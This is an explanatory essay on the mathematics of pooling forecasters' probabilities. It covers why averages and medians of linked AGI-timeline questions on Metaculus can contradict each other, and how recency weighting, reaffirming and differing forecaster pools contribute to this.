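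The weights also can't vary from question to question, even though it would be natural to give people more weight on the subjects they know best. Suppose Dev, who knows the industry, gives 70% to a company and 20% to a government, and Elsa, who has worked for a ministry, gives 30% and 60%. A site that used only Dev's number for companies and only Elsa's for governments would publish 70% and 60%, which add up to 130%.

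The theorem's first assumption is too strong for real platforms, which don't ask about every combination of events. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) covers smaller sets of questions. One case is a nested set, in which the events can be ordered so that each implies the next, such as "AGI by 2028", "AGI by 2029" and "AGI by 2030". For nested sets, rules other than the average can satisfy the same requirements, which is why medians cause no inconsistency on a single date question.

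Adding a second milestone doesn't cause a contradiction either, if the only constraint is that general AI can't come before weak AI. When every forecaster's curves follow that order, the median curves do too, and one person could coherently hold any two curves that follow it.

A site's median forecasts may be coherent for two date questions but stop being coherent when it adds a question about the time between them. For example, "weak AI by the end of 2030", "general AI within four years of weak AI" and "no general AI by the end of 2034" can't all be true, although any two of them can. Dietrich and List prove that when a set of questions includes three or more events linked in this way, any coherent rule that aggregates each question separately must be a weighted average, which the median is not. Their proof also assumes that if every forecaster could be certain of one event given another,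 the aggregate must leave that certainty possible.

In the yes/no case, the same kinds of requirement allow only a dictatorship, in which the group's answers are always those of one particular person. A weighted average of yes and no, counted as 1 and 0, is usually a fraction, which is not an allowed answer. An average of probabilities is itself a probability, so a group of forecasters can escape the dilemma, unlike a voting committee.

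### Multiplying averaged forecasts

The theorem rules out contradictions among averaged probabilities of events. A conditional probability is a ratio of two such probabilities, and averaging these ratios reintroduces contradictions.

Suppose Gita gives a 90% probability to weak AI before 2030 and, if that happens, 90% to general AI before 2034. Hal gives 10% to weak AI before 2030 and, if that happens, 10% to general AI before 2034. Gita's probability that both happen is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and Hal's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their average for both happening is 41%. But the average forecast on each of the two published questions is 50%, and a reader who multiplies the two averages gets 25%.

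The missing 16 points come from the link between the two sets of answers. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that person *i* gives to the condition, *qᵢ* their probability for the second event given the condition, and *wᵢ* their weight. Write *p̄* and *q̄* for the averages. Then

w₁p₁q₁ + … + wₙpₙqₙ = p̄q̄ + [w₁(p₁ − p̄)(q₁ − q̄) + … + wₙ(pₙ − p̄)(qₙ − q̄)].

The term in square brackets is the covariance. It is positive when the people who find the condition likely also find the second event likely given the condition, as with Gita and Hal, and the product of the averages is then too low. If Gita instead gave 90% to the condition and 10% to the second event given the condition, and Hal gave 10% and 90%, both would give 9% to the two events together. The product of the averages would still be 25%, which is far too high.

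Long chains of conditional forecasts magnify the error. If Gita gives 90% and Hal 10% to each of four steps, conditional on the earlier ones, their average probability for the whole chain is 33%, but multiplying the four averages gives 6%.

The repair follows from the product rule. The site needs a conditional forecast *q\** that gives the right joint probability when multiplied by *p̄*, so

q\* = (w₁p₁q₁ + … + wₙpₙqₙ) / (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ).

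This is still a weighted average of the conditional forecasts, but each person's weight is now proportional to *wᵢpᵢ*, their usual weight times the probability they gave to the condition. For Gita and Hal, the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so *q\** = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and 50% × 82% = 41%.

These weights follow from treating the average as the forecast of someone who thinks Gita and Hal are equally likely to be right. If weak AI arrives before 2030, that person should trust Gita more, because she expected it and Hal did not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives odds of nine to one in her favour.

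Averaging a conditional forecast with two branches requires two sets of weights. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the condition in the "yes" branch, and to the probability they gave against it in the "no" branch. Suppose Gita gives a 90% chance that weak AI comes before 2030 and, if it does, a 90% chance of general AI before 2034. Hal gives 10% for each. If weak AI does not come before 2030, both give a 20% chance of general AI before 2034. Gita's overall probability for general AI before 2034 is then 83% and Hal's is 19%, so the average is 51%. Combining the plain averages of the branches gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%, while combining the weighted averages gives 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 20% = 51%.

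A site can compute these weights only for people who answered the parent question as well as the conditional one. The weights also don't make medians obey the product rule. Suppose three people give 90%, 60% and 20% to the condition, and 20%, 50% and 90% to the second event given the condition. Their joint probabilities are 18%, 30% and 18%, with a median of 18%, while the product of the medians is 60% × 50% = 30%. With the new weights, the median conditional forecast is 20%, because the person who gave 90% to the condition has more than half the weight. The product is then 60% × 20% = 12%, which still isn't 18%. Medians do obey the product rule, at least for an odd number of equally weighted people, when ordering the people by forecast gives the same order on both questions.

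Averaging can also make events look related when every forecaster considers them independent. Suppose Gita gives 90% and Hal gives 10% both to AGI before 2030 and to a crewed landing on Mars before 2040, and each thinks the two events are independent. Their average joint probability is again 41%. But their average forecast for each event is 50%, so the joint probability would be 25% if the events were independent. The averages therefore make AGI appear to raise the chance of a Mars landing, which neither Gita nor Hal believes.

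### Updating before or after pooling

Norman Dalkey, who had helped to develop the Delphi method of surveying experts in rounds, raised a related objection to linear pooling in 1975. Suppose weak AI arrives in 2029. Before then, Gita's and Hal's forecasts averaged 50% for weak AI before 2030, and 41% for weak AI before 2030 followed by general AI before 2034. Updating those averages on weak AI's arrival gives 41/50 = 82% for general AI before 2034. But if Gita and Hal each update their own forecasts first, Gita gives 90% and Hal gives 10%, which average to 50%.

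Updating a probability by assuming that something has happened is called conditionalization, and Dalkey's point is that the result depends on whether you average the forecasts before or after doing it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, adds that this is so "at least if you use the same weights before and after the evidence". With the new weights of 0.9 and 0.1, both orders give 82%. On a platform that keeps everyone's weight the same, even if nobody changed their mind, the implied forecast for general AI would fall from 82% to 50% on the day weak AI arrived.

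Geometric pooling removes the problem. The site first lists a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must happen. For each one, it multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight. With two equally weighted people, this means taking the square root of the product. It then rescales the results so that they add to 100%. Here is the calculation for Gita and Hal.

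| | Gita | Hal | Square root of the product | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI before 2030, general AI before 2034 | 81% | 1% | 0.09 | 18.75% |
| Weak AI before 2030, general AI later or never | 9% | 9% | 0.09 | 18.75% |
| No weak AI before 2030 | 10% | 90% | 0.30 | 62.5% |

If weak AI arrives before 2030, updating the pool gives 50% to general AI before 2034. If Gita and Hal update first, to 90% and 10%, their geometric pool is also 50%. A pooling rule is called externally Bayesian if pooling and updating on shared evidence always give the same result in either order. Dietrich and List prove that geometric pooling has this property if the weights are fixed and add up to 1 and nobody gives any possibility a probability of zero. This is because the evidence multiplies each person's probability by the same factor, and since the weights add up to 1, it multiplies the pool by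 that factor too.

Conversely, according to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), an externally Bayesian rule must be a geometric pool if, before rescaling, it calculates each possibility's value only from the members' probabilities for that possibility.

Geometric pooling lacks eventwise independence. In the table, the pool gives 37.5% to weak AI before 2030. But if the site asked only about weak AI, it would pool 90% and 10% and publish 50%. Adding a follow-up question about general AI would therefore lower the published probability of weak AI by 12.5 points, even though Gita and Hal still held the same views. McConway proved that a pooling method is unaffected by such changes to the list of questions if and only if it aggregates each event separately.

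*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022), citing the statistician Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues, reports that no pooling formula can both give the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling, and give the same probability for a combined event whether its parts are added up before or after pooling. Dietrich and List note a trivial exception, which is to copy one person's forecasts.

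Geometric pooling is therefore a poor fit for a platform that publishes one question at a time. To use it consistently, the platform would need every member's probabilities for every combination of outcomes on the linked questions, which means up to 1,024 combinations for ten yes/no questions. It is easy to apply the rule to each yes/no question separately by averaging the logarithms of the odds, but the results for different questions may then be inconsistent with each other.

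Pettigrew found a similar difficulty with a much smaller set of questions. Two imaginary epidemiologists, Carmen and Donal, forecast whether the next flu pandemic will come in 2019, in 2020 or in neither year. Carmen gives 20%, 30% and 50%, and Donal gives 60%, 30% and 10%. Linear pooling gives 70% for "2019 or 2020", whether we average their forecasts for each year and add the results or average their forecasts for the combined event. Geometric pooling gives 74.3% if we pool the three basic outcomes and add the results for 2019 and 2020. It gives 72.8% if we include the combined event as a fourth forecast and find the coherent set of four probabilities closest to both experts' forecasts, using the distance measure normally paired with geometric pooling. Pettigrew counts this as a reason to prefer linear pooling.

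### Replies to the objections

Some statisticians think these failures don't matter, because a pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief and so needn't behave like one. The paper on material flow analysis cites Dennis Lindley, and Christian Genest and James Zidek, for this objection. It seems a good defence of publishing a median, which can be a useful summary of a group even if no member could hold all the group's medians at once. But it doesn't justify multiplying two published probabilities or subtracting two published dates, because that arithmetic assumes the pooled figures behave like one person's beliefs.

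*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) rejects the requirement to pool each question separately. In its example, Mr. X asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question show which professor to trust about the first, so the paper concludes that this professor should get all the weight. Pooling only the answers about Nixon's home would waste this information. Similarly, if someone on a forecasting platform gives general AI an earlier date than weak AI, their forecasts on both questions probably deserve less weight, but a rule that treats each question in isolation can't make that adjustment.

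Dietrich and List also find eventwise independence hard to defend for artificial combinations of events. They see no reason why the group's probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination and not on their views about snow and about wind. Their arguments for independence are practical. It is easy to apply, and nobody can change the result for one event by adding or removing other events. Both advantages matter to a website with thousands of questions.

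Dalkey's objection is weaker if forecasters have different information. Dietrich and List argue that updating and pooling should give the same result in either order when everyone has the same evidence but interprets it differently. If the evidence is private, the group may have more evidence than any one member. Suppose several experts start with a low probability and each moves to 90% because of a separate private discovery. Together, their discoveries justify more than 90%, which neither a linear nor a geometric average of their forecasts can produce. Most evidence about AGI dates is public, so the objection still largely applies there, except perhaps to forecasters who work inside AI companies.

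Pettigrew defends linear pooling on grounds of accuracy. If the members are coherent and an aggregate is not a weighted average of their forecasts, there is another aggregate that every member expects to be more accurate. This holds for any scoring rule under which people expect to do best by reporting their true probabilities. Dev, Elsa and Femi would therefore all expect some other set of numbers to score better than the medians of 75%, 75% and 20% in the earlier table. The median on any one yes/no question is a weighted average for some choice of weights, but these three medians would need different weights for different questions.

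Finally, the error from multiplying averages is small when forecasters nearly agree. The error is the covariance of the two sets of forecasts, which can't be larger than the product of their standard deviations. If each set has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the joint probability will be within one point of the right one. Gita's and Hal's forecasts have standard deviations of 40 points, which allows the error of 16. Forecasters disagree far more about AGI than about next quarter's inflation, so the error can be much larger for AGI forecasts. Even an error of one point is large if the joint probability is only 2%.

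A site can also avoid the contradictions by changing what it collects or publishes. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) proposes aggregating the basic events first and letting the results constrain the probabilities of the events that depend on them. Under this approach, the majority votes of Dev, Elsa and Femi give "yes" to general AI by the end of 2034, because the group accepts both premises, although two of the three people reject the conclusion. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) also surveys methods that use imprecise probabilities, representing a group by a range or set of probabilities. A site that kept both Gita's and Hal's forecasts in this way would show 10% to 90% for weak AI before 2030 and 1% to 81% for both events, which avoids the contradiction but leaves no single number to quote.

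The site can also do the arithmetic before aggregating, by calculating each person's joint probability from their own answers and then averaging the results. For Gita and Hal, this gives 41%. For gaps, the site has to ask each person for the gap directly, or for a joint forecast of both dates. The calculation can include only people who have answered every question it uses.

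## Recency weighting and old forecasts

If each forecaster's answers to two linked questions are consistent, and each forecaster has the same weight on both, the aggregates can't be in the wrong order. On Metaculus the weights usually differ, because newer forecasts count for more and someone who updated their forecast on general AI yesterday may have a two-year-old forecast on weak AI.

### The weighting formula

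For each question, Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 8,100 times as much as the oldest.

Only the order of the forecasts matters, not the time between them. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, whose author works for Metaculus, points out that this can have very different effects on questions with a lot of updating. A forecast from last week may be among the oldest on a busy question, while one from last year may still be among the most recent on a quiet one.

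If a question has *N* forecasters, a forecast *k* places behind the newest has about e^(−k/(2√N)) times the newest one's weight. The weight halves roughly every 1.4√N places. This fits the site's rule of thumb that about √N people have to forecast or update to change the Community Prediction substantially. With 1,800 forecasters, √N is 42, and the newest 42 forecasts hold 40% of the weight. If 42 people all moved to a probability higher than anyone else's, the weighted median would rise to about the 83rd percentile of the remaining forecasts.

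Adding up the weights directly gives these figures for a small and a large question.

| | 94 forecasters | 1,800 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the newest forecast | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Newest forecasts that hold half the weight | 12 | 57 |
| Newest forecasts that hold 90% of the weight | 36 | 186 |
| Weight of the older half of the forecasts | 4% | 0.0003% |
| Effective number of forecasters | 33 | 164 |

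The effective number of forecasters is the number of equally weighted people whose average would have the same sampling precision. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

effective number = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

The Metaculus weights sum to about (2√N − 1.5) × e^√N, and their squares sum to about √N × e^(2√N). The effective number is therefore close to 4√N − 6, which is within one of the exact figure for both questions in the table. A question needs about four times as many forecasters to double its effective number.

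If the forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and their order is unrelated to their values, the average of 1,800 equally weighted forecasts has a standard error of 0.6 points. With the Metaculus weights, the standard error is 2 points for 1,800 forecasters and 4.4 points for 94. Two questions with 1,800 forecasters each can therefore differ by two or three points just because of the order in which people last visited them.

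Forecasts also cluster because people respond to the same news and can see the Community Prediction. This clustering makes the true precision lower than the effective number would imply.

### An ordering constraint broken by weights alone

Take an optimist and a sceptic who both answer two questions about 2030.

| | Weak AGI by 2030 | Strong AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 80% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 10% |
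| Equal weights | 55% | 45% |
| Sceptic updated last | 48% | 38% |
| Optimist updated last | 62% | 52% |

With two forecasters, the formula gives the newer forecast 60% of the weight and the older one 40%. If the sceptic was the last to update on weak AGI and the optimist was the last to update on strong AGI, the site would publish averages of 48% for weak AGI and 52% for strong AGI. Strong AGI would look more likely than weak AGI, although both people think it is ten points less likely.

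A weighted median would make the contradiction worse. The newer forecaster has more than half the weight, so the medians would be 20% for weak AGI and 80% for strong AGI.

A larger group makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In a group of optimists and sceptics with these views, the average forecast for weak AGI is 20% plus 70 points times the optimists' share of the weight, and for strong AGI it is 10% plus 70 points times their share on that question. Strong AGI gets the higher average when the optimists' share is more than about 14 percentage points higher on the strong question than on the weak one. A smaller difference is enough if the two camps disagree more, or if each camp's forecasts for the two milestones are closer together.

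Suppose half of a group of 94 people are optimists, and the order in which people last updated their forecasts is random and unrelated between the two questions. Using a normal approximation, the chance that the averages are in the wrong order is about 8%. With 1,800 people, it is about 0.3%.

But real updates aren't random. A striking demonstration might lead optimists to forecast on the strong question in the same week that a disappointing test result leads sceptics to forecast on the weak one. If the newest 57 of 1,800 forecasts all came from sceptics on the weak question and from optimists on the strong one, and the two camps split the remaining weight equally, the averages would be about 38% on the weak question and 62% on the strong one.

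The same problem can affect date questions. If the site averages people's cumulative probabilities, the weights apply to each person's whole curve. An optimist with a lot of weight on the general AI question and little on the weak AI question pulls the combined curve for general AI towards earlier dates but hardly affects the one for weak AI. The two median dates can then end up in the wrong order, with general AI before weak AI.

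### Reaffirming a forecast

Forecasters who haven't changed their minds can still have their forecasts count as recent by submitting them again, which Metaculus calls reaffirming. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button for this and a way to list one's oldest forecasts. According to the announcement, reaffirming doesn't affect individual scores but should make the aggregates more accurate.

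Reaffirming a forecast can change an aggregate a lot even when nobody has changed their view. If 1,800 forecasters are split evenly between the optimists and sceptics above, with half the weight on each side, their average for weak AGI is 55%. If 42 sceptics then reaffirm their 20%, those 42 get 40% of the weight, and the average falls to 41%. A reader who saw the 14-point fall would probably look for bad news about AI to explain it.

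Recency weighting makes the aggregate a better guide to current opinion if people who reaffirm their forecasts have thought about the question again. Readers can't tell from the published number whether they have. Old forecasts may also still represent what the people who made them believe, since many people who stand by a forecast don't return to reaffirm it.

On a page that groups several questions, one click reaffirms all of a person's forecasts in the group. This helps keep each person's place in the queue similar across the linked questions, as the ordering proof requires. The two main AGI questions are on different pages, so a person has to reaffirm each forecast separately.

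New forecasts can also make an aggregate slower to change. A blog post by a Metaculus employee, *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus*, recalculated Community Predictions with each user left out in turn and compared the accuracy. Over 90% of contributions changed the Brier score, a measure of error, by no more than 2%. But some users who had predicted close to the current Community Prediction changed the score by more than 10%.

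The post suggests that copying the displayed number makes it "a bit more sticky and slower to update". Each copy adds weight at the current median, so later forecasts have to outweigh the copies before the median can move past them. If newcomers copy the number on one AGI question but think independently on another, the second question's median will respond sooner to the same news.

### Withdrawal and automatic withdrawal

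Forecasters can also withdraw, which removes their forecasts from the Community Prediction from then on but leaves its past values unchanged. In the FAQ's example with forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20%, the median drops from 60% to 50% when the forecaster at 60% withdraws, even though the other two haven't changed their forecasts.

By default, Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without the forecaster updating or reaffirming it. Metaculus sends a reminder email beforehand, and members can change the percentage in their settings.

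How long a forecast takes to expire by default depends on when the question opens and when it closes to new forecasts. A yes/no question that opens in January 2026 and closes at the end of 2030 lasts five years, so forecasts on it expire after six months. The two main AGI questions date from 2020. If they accept forecasts until the end of their date ranges, around 2200, they last about 180 years and forecasts expire after about 18 years. If they closed in 2050 instead, forecasts would expire after about three years.

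Date questions with a long retention period keep many old forecasts, while the matching yes/no questions drop theirs. Suppose the optimist and the sceptic forecast weak AGI on a yes/no question that removes old forecasts after six months, and strong AGI on a date question that keeps them for years. The sceptic reaffirms both forecasts, but the optimist forgets to. After six months, the yes/no question shows only the sceptic's 20% for weak AGI. The date question still includes the optimist's forecast and, if it uses an average, shows 38% for strong AGI by 2030.

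On a question with 1,800 forecasts, the oldest 900 together hold about three millionths of the weight. Forecasts from 2020 are therefore unlikely to explain a lower quartile that has already passed, like the one for weak AI in October 2026. Forecasts that are a few weeks or months old could easily explain it, because they may still be among the newest few hundred.

But old forecasts also affect the weights of newer ones, because the numbering starts from the oldest. Forecast number 1,800 has 1.2% more weight than number 1,799, while number 900 has 1.7% more than number 899. If the 900 people with the oldest forecasts withdrew, the remaining forecasts would be renumbered from 1 to 900 and their weights would fall off more steeply with age. The newest 40 forecasts would then hold half the weight, instead of the newest 57, and the effective number of forecasters would drop from 164 to 114. Removing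 forecasts that have almost no weight would therefore make the aggregate respond faster to news but also make it noisier.

### Busy and quiet questions

The formula also makes questions respond to the same news at different speeds. After a major announcement, new forecasts make up half the total weight once about 57 people have updated on a question with 1,800 forecasters, or about 12 people on a question with 94. How long this takes depends on how often forecasters update.

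If people update once a year on average, the larger question receives about five updates a day and the smaller receives one every four days. New forecasts would then take about 12 days to reach half the weight on the larger question and about six and a half weeks on the smaller. When people update equally often on both questions, new forecasts gain weight faster on the larger one, because it needs only about five times as many updates to reach half the weight but receives 19 times as many.

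The difference can temporarily reverse the order of two milestones. Suppose the smaller question is about weak AGI and the larger one is about strong AGI, and an announcement raises everybody's probability of weak AGI by 2030 from 20% to 70%, and of strong AGI from 15% to 60%. Two weeks later, people who have updated their forecasts hold 21% of the weight on the weak AGI question and 57% on the strong AGI question.

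| | Weak AGI by 2030 | Strong AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's view before the news | 20% | 15% |
| Everyone's view after the news | 70% | 60% |
| Published average after two weeks | 30% | 41% |
| Published median after two weeks | 20% | 60% |

The median is a more extreme case because it doesn't move until the new forecasts have half the weight, and then it jumps. Real forecasts are spread out, so the jump would be smaller, but *Analysing individual contributions* also describes the recency-weighted median as "a bit jumpy at times".

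Unlike a disagreement about definitions, this kind of contradiction should disappear as people update the slower question. It can last for months if few people visit that question. It can also last if people keep updating one question in response to news that is never reflected in the other.

Between June and October 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AI moved about ten months earlier, and the median for general AI moved about 27 months earlier. Recency weighting may have contributed to the difference if people updated the general AI question more often over those months. But a later date has more room to move, and good news about AI could reasonably shorten the expected time between the two milestones as well as the time to the first. Distinguishing these explanations would require the dates of individual updates on both questions, not just two readings of each median.

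### Does recency weighting improve accuracy?

Later forecasters can use evidence that earlier ones didn't have, so discounting old forecasts ought to help. But it throws away information when nothing has changed. If 94 forecasts are all still relevant, averaging them equally is more precise than giving 12 people half the weight. The best amount of discounting depends on how quickly old forecasts go out of date, which varies between questions.

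Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, tested several ways of discounting older forecasts on 650 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. On average, the questions were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts. They calculated each method's aggregate at an early, a middle and a late point in each question's life and scored it against the outcome.

The method that gives the paper its name is meant to detect when opinion last changed. For every point in the sequence of forecasts, it estimates how likely it is that the forecasts before and after came from different distributions, by sorting them into five equal ranges of probability and comparing the counts. Each forecast's weight is the probability that the last change in opinion came before it. The weights decline gradually with age if there has been no clear change, but older forecasts lose most of their weight at once after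 an abrupt one.

For example, a burst of forecasts in August 2017 seemed to mark a change of opinion about whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019. The method gave forecasts made after the burst weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier forecasts weights below 0.25.

The table gives the results for weighted medians. The last column, which doesn't come from the study, shows how quickly each rule discounts old forecasts on a question with 893 forecasts.

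| Weighting | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Skill compared with the unweighted median | Newest forecasts that hold half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0 | 447 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | +0.060 | depends on the question |
| Newest 20% only | 0.143 | −0.135 | 90 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | −0.211 | 7 |
| Metaculus's formula | not tested | not tested | 40 |

A skill of 1 would mean perfect forecasts, and a negative skill means the method did worse than the unweighted median. The newest 20% of forecasts had the same average Brier score as the unweighted median but a negative skill, because the study calculates skill for each question and then averages the results. Doing slightly worse on a question that the unweighted median got almost exactly right therefore lowers the average a lot. Under a logarithmic score, the skill of the newest 20% was −0.011 with a standard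 error of about 0.015, which is too close to zero to show that they did worse.

Simple discounting by age did no better than ignoring age, and exponential decay did worse. These results don't settle how well Metaculus's formula works, because it discounts old forecasts much more slowly than the study's exponential rule and faster than the rule that keeps the newest 20%. However, a gentler exponential rule might not have done much better, since Hassoun and colleagues reported that the rate of decay made little difference unless it was very steep.

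The study also couldn't keep only each person's latest forecast, as Metaculus does, because its data didn't identify forecasters. Its unweighted median therefore includes forecasts that people had already replaced, and someone who updated ten times counts ten times. On Metaculus, dropping replaced forecasts already removes some out-of-date information, which probably leaves less for recency weighting to correct.

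The other evidence is indirect. *Analysing individual contributions* calls the recency-weighted median "genuinely hard to beat", but didn't compare it with an unweighted median. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found that the full crowd usually beat a few of the best past forecasters, and suggests that frequent updates may be part of the reason. Ten good forecasters who meet for one afternoon may beat a crowd of 200 that day, but the crowd could be more accurate over two years because some of its members keep updating. One reader of the post suggested that outdated forecasts might explain the whole result, if the best forecasters often didn't update theirs.

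Hassoun and colleagues also tested their method on single-number forecasts for questions with numerical answers, where it still did better than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin. AGI date questions differ from both tests because forecasters submit whole distributions and the questions have been open for more than six years, compared with an average of 145 days in the study. Forecasts from 2020 are almost certainly out of date on these questions, so some discounting seems justified. Giving a person the same weight on both questions, perhaps based on the average age of their two forecasts, would still discount old views and would preserve the order of the milestones.

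## Different people on different questions

In the examples so far, every optimist and sceptic answered both questions. But Metaculus members choose what to forecast, and most skip most questions. A question's forecaster pool is the group of people whose forecasts enter its aggregate. Linked questions with different pools can have contradictory aggregates even when every forecast is new and everyone has equal weight.

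Optimists might make up 30% of the forecasters on a question about weak AGI and 80% on a question about strong AGI.

| | Weak AGI by 2030 | Strong AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists' forecast | 80% | 60% |
| Sceptics' forecast | 30% | 10% |
| Optimists' share of the pool | 30% | 80% |
| Average | 45% | 50% |
| Median | 30% | 60% |

Every forecaster thinks strong AGI is 20 points less likely than weak AGI, yet the average forecast for strong AGI is five points higher and the median is 30 points higher.

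In this example, the averages reverse only if the optimists' share of the pool is more than 40 points higher on the strong question, because each average is the sceptics' forecast plus 50 points times the optimists' share. If the site had equal numbers of optimists and sceptics, the shares in the table would mean that sceptics were 2.3 times as likely as optimists to answer the weak question, and optimists were four times as likely as sceptics to answer the strong one. That is a large difference in who answers two questions on the same subject. If people saw the two milestones as closer together, so that each camp put strong AGI only five points below weak AGI, the optimists' share would need to be only a little more than ten points higher.

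Medians are more sensitive to small differences between the pools. Even if optimists made up 49% of the weak AGI pool and 51% of the strong AGI pool, the medians would still be 30% and 60%, respectively.

### Forecasters who skip questions

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. It has three forecasters and two events, *p* and *q*, and each forecaster answers two of three questions.

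| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* happens | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67.5% |
| *q* happens | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% |
| Both happen | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% |

All three are coherent, but the averages make both events together twice as likely as *q* alone, which is impossible.

The contradiction comes from the missing answers. Bob gave a 40% chance of both events happening, so to be coherent he would have to give *q* at least 40%. Alice gave *q* 20%, so she would have to give both events happening at most 20%. If Bob had answered 40% for *q* and Alice had answered 20% for both events happening, the two averages would each have been 30%. Any other coherent answers would have raised the average for *q* or lowered the average for both events happening, so the contradiction disappears if everyone answers both questions coherently.

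A site could make people answer linked questions together, but Predd and colleagues point out that experts may feel unqualified to judge some events, and they treat abstaining as a legitimate way to express ignorance. Their method instead adjusts the pooled numbers to the nearest coherent set.

Selective answering can also remove a contradiction. Suppose a site has equal numbers of people like Gita, who gave 90% both to weak AI and to general AI following it, and people like Hal, who gave 10% to both. If they all answer both questions, multiplying the averages gives 50% × 50% = 25% instead of the correct 41%. Suppose instead that everyone answers the question on weak AI, but each person's chance of answering the conditional question is proportional to their forecast for weak AI. Nine people like Gita then answer it for every one like Hal, so the average conditional forecast is 82%, and 50%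 × 82% gives the correct 41%.

Metaculus questions that begin "Five years after AGI" may benefit from this if people who think AGI is remote skip them. An exact match would be luck, though, and people might skip these questions for other reasons.

### A limit on reversals

The more the pools overlap, the less they can reverse an ordering of averages. Let *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* be the probabilities that person *i* gives to the easier and the harder milestone. Suppose people 1 to *m* answer both questions, have the same weight *wᵢ* on each, and together hold a share *s* of the total weight. Everyone else answers only one of the questions. Let *a* be the average forecast of those who answer only the easier question, and *b* the average of those who answer only the harder one. Then

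average for B − average for A = [w₁(B₁ − A₁) + … + wₘ(Bₘ − Aₘ)] + (1 − s)(b − a).

Coherent forecasters never give the harder milestone a higher probability than the easier one, so the term in square brackets is zero or negative. Since *b* is at most 100% and *a* is at least 0%, the harder milestone's average can exceed the easier one's by at most 1 − *s*. If the same people carry 90% of the weight in both averages, differences between the pools can reverse the order by at most ten percentage points.

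In the opening example, two pools of equal size overlap most when they share optimists making up 30% of each pool and sceptics making up 20%. That makes *s* 50% and the simple limit 50 points. The actual reversal is only the five points in the table, because the shared members put strong AGI 20 points below weak AGI, which contributes −10 points. The rest of the weak pool are sceptics, who give weak AGI 30%, and the rest of the strong pool are optimists, who give strong AGI 60%. The difference between these forecasts contributes 15 points.

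The limit also holds when people's weights differ between the questions, if *s* counts only the smaller of each person's two weights. Any extra weight a person has on one question is then treated as if it belonged to someone else. This lets the limit cover recency weighting and different pools at the same time.

Two large pools can share nearly all their members and still have a low *s*. Suppose 1,743 people answer both questions in the same order, and then 57 newcomers answer only the one on general AI. Under the Metaculus formula, the newest 57 of the 1,800 forecasts on that question get half the weight, so *s* falls from 100% to 50%. The averages could reverse by up to 50 points, even though 97% of the people who answered the general AI question also answered the other one.

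The value of *s* is also low when everyone in a small pool belongs to a much larger one. With equal weights, *s* is only 10% for a pool of 100 people who all belong to a pool of 1,000.

If the average probability for a harder milestone is 15 percentage points higher than for an easier one, then either at least 15% of the forecasters' weight differs between the two questions or some forecasters are incoherent.

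For date questions that use a mixture, the limit applies to the cumulative probability at every date. If *s* is 75%, the harder milestone's cumulative probability is never more than 25 percentage points above the easier one's, so the harder milestone's median date can't fall before the easier one's lower quartile.

The example with 49% and 51% optimists shows that medians of probabilities have no similar limit in percentage points, but they do have one in ranks. If *s* is 90%, the median for the harder milestone can't be higher than the 60th percentile of forecasts for the easier one. At least 60% of the weight on the easier question is at or below that percentile, and at most ten points of it can be missing from the harder question. The people who hold the other 50 points gave the harder milestone a probability no higher than they gave the easier one, so at least half the weight on the harder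 question is also at or below that percentile.

### Noise from small pools

A small sample of forecasters gives a less precise aggregate, even if it is drawn at random from the site's members. When forecasts have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the standard error of the median is about 1.25 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Its last column uses the effective number of forecasters under recency weighting instead of the number of people.

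| Forecasters | Standard error, equal weights | Standard error, Metaculus weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 3.1 points | 5.4 points |
| 357 | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,800 | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |

With the Metaculus weights, the difference between the medians of separate groups of 100 and 1,800 people has a standard error of about six percentage points. If members on the whole think strong AGI is five points less likely than weak AGI, there is about a 20% chance that the median for strong AGI will be higher than the median for weak AGI.

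The error is larger when opinion is split. Suppose 55% of members are sceptics who forecast 30% and 45% are optimists who forecast 80%. The median of all members is 30%, but a random pool of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing more optimists than sceptics, which would move its median to 80%. With recency weights, the chance of an 80% median is about 28% for a pool of 100 and still about 10% for a pool of 1,800.

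On date questions, the noise in the group's median depends on how spread out the forecasters' own median dates are. If 10% of forecasters have a median date in each calendar year near the middle of the group, the median of 100 forecasters' median dates has a standard error of six months, or ten months with recency weights. With 1,800 forecasters, the standard errors are about six weeks and five months.

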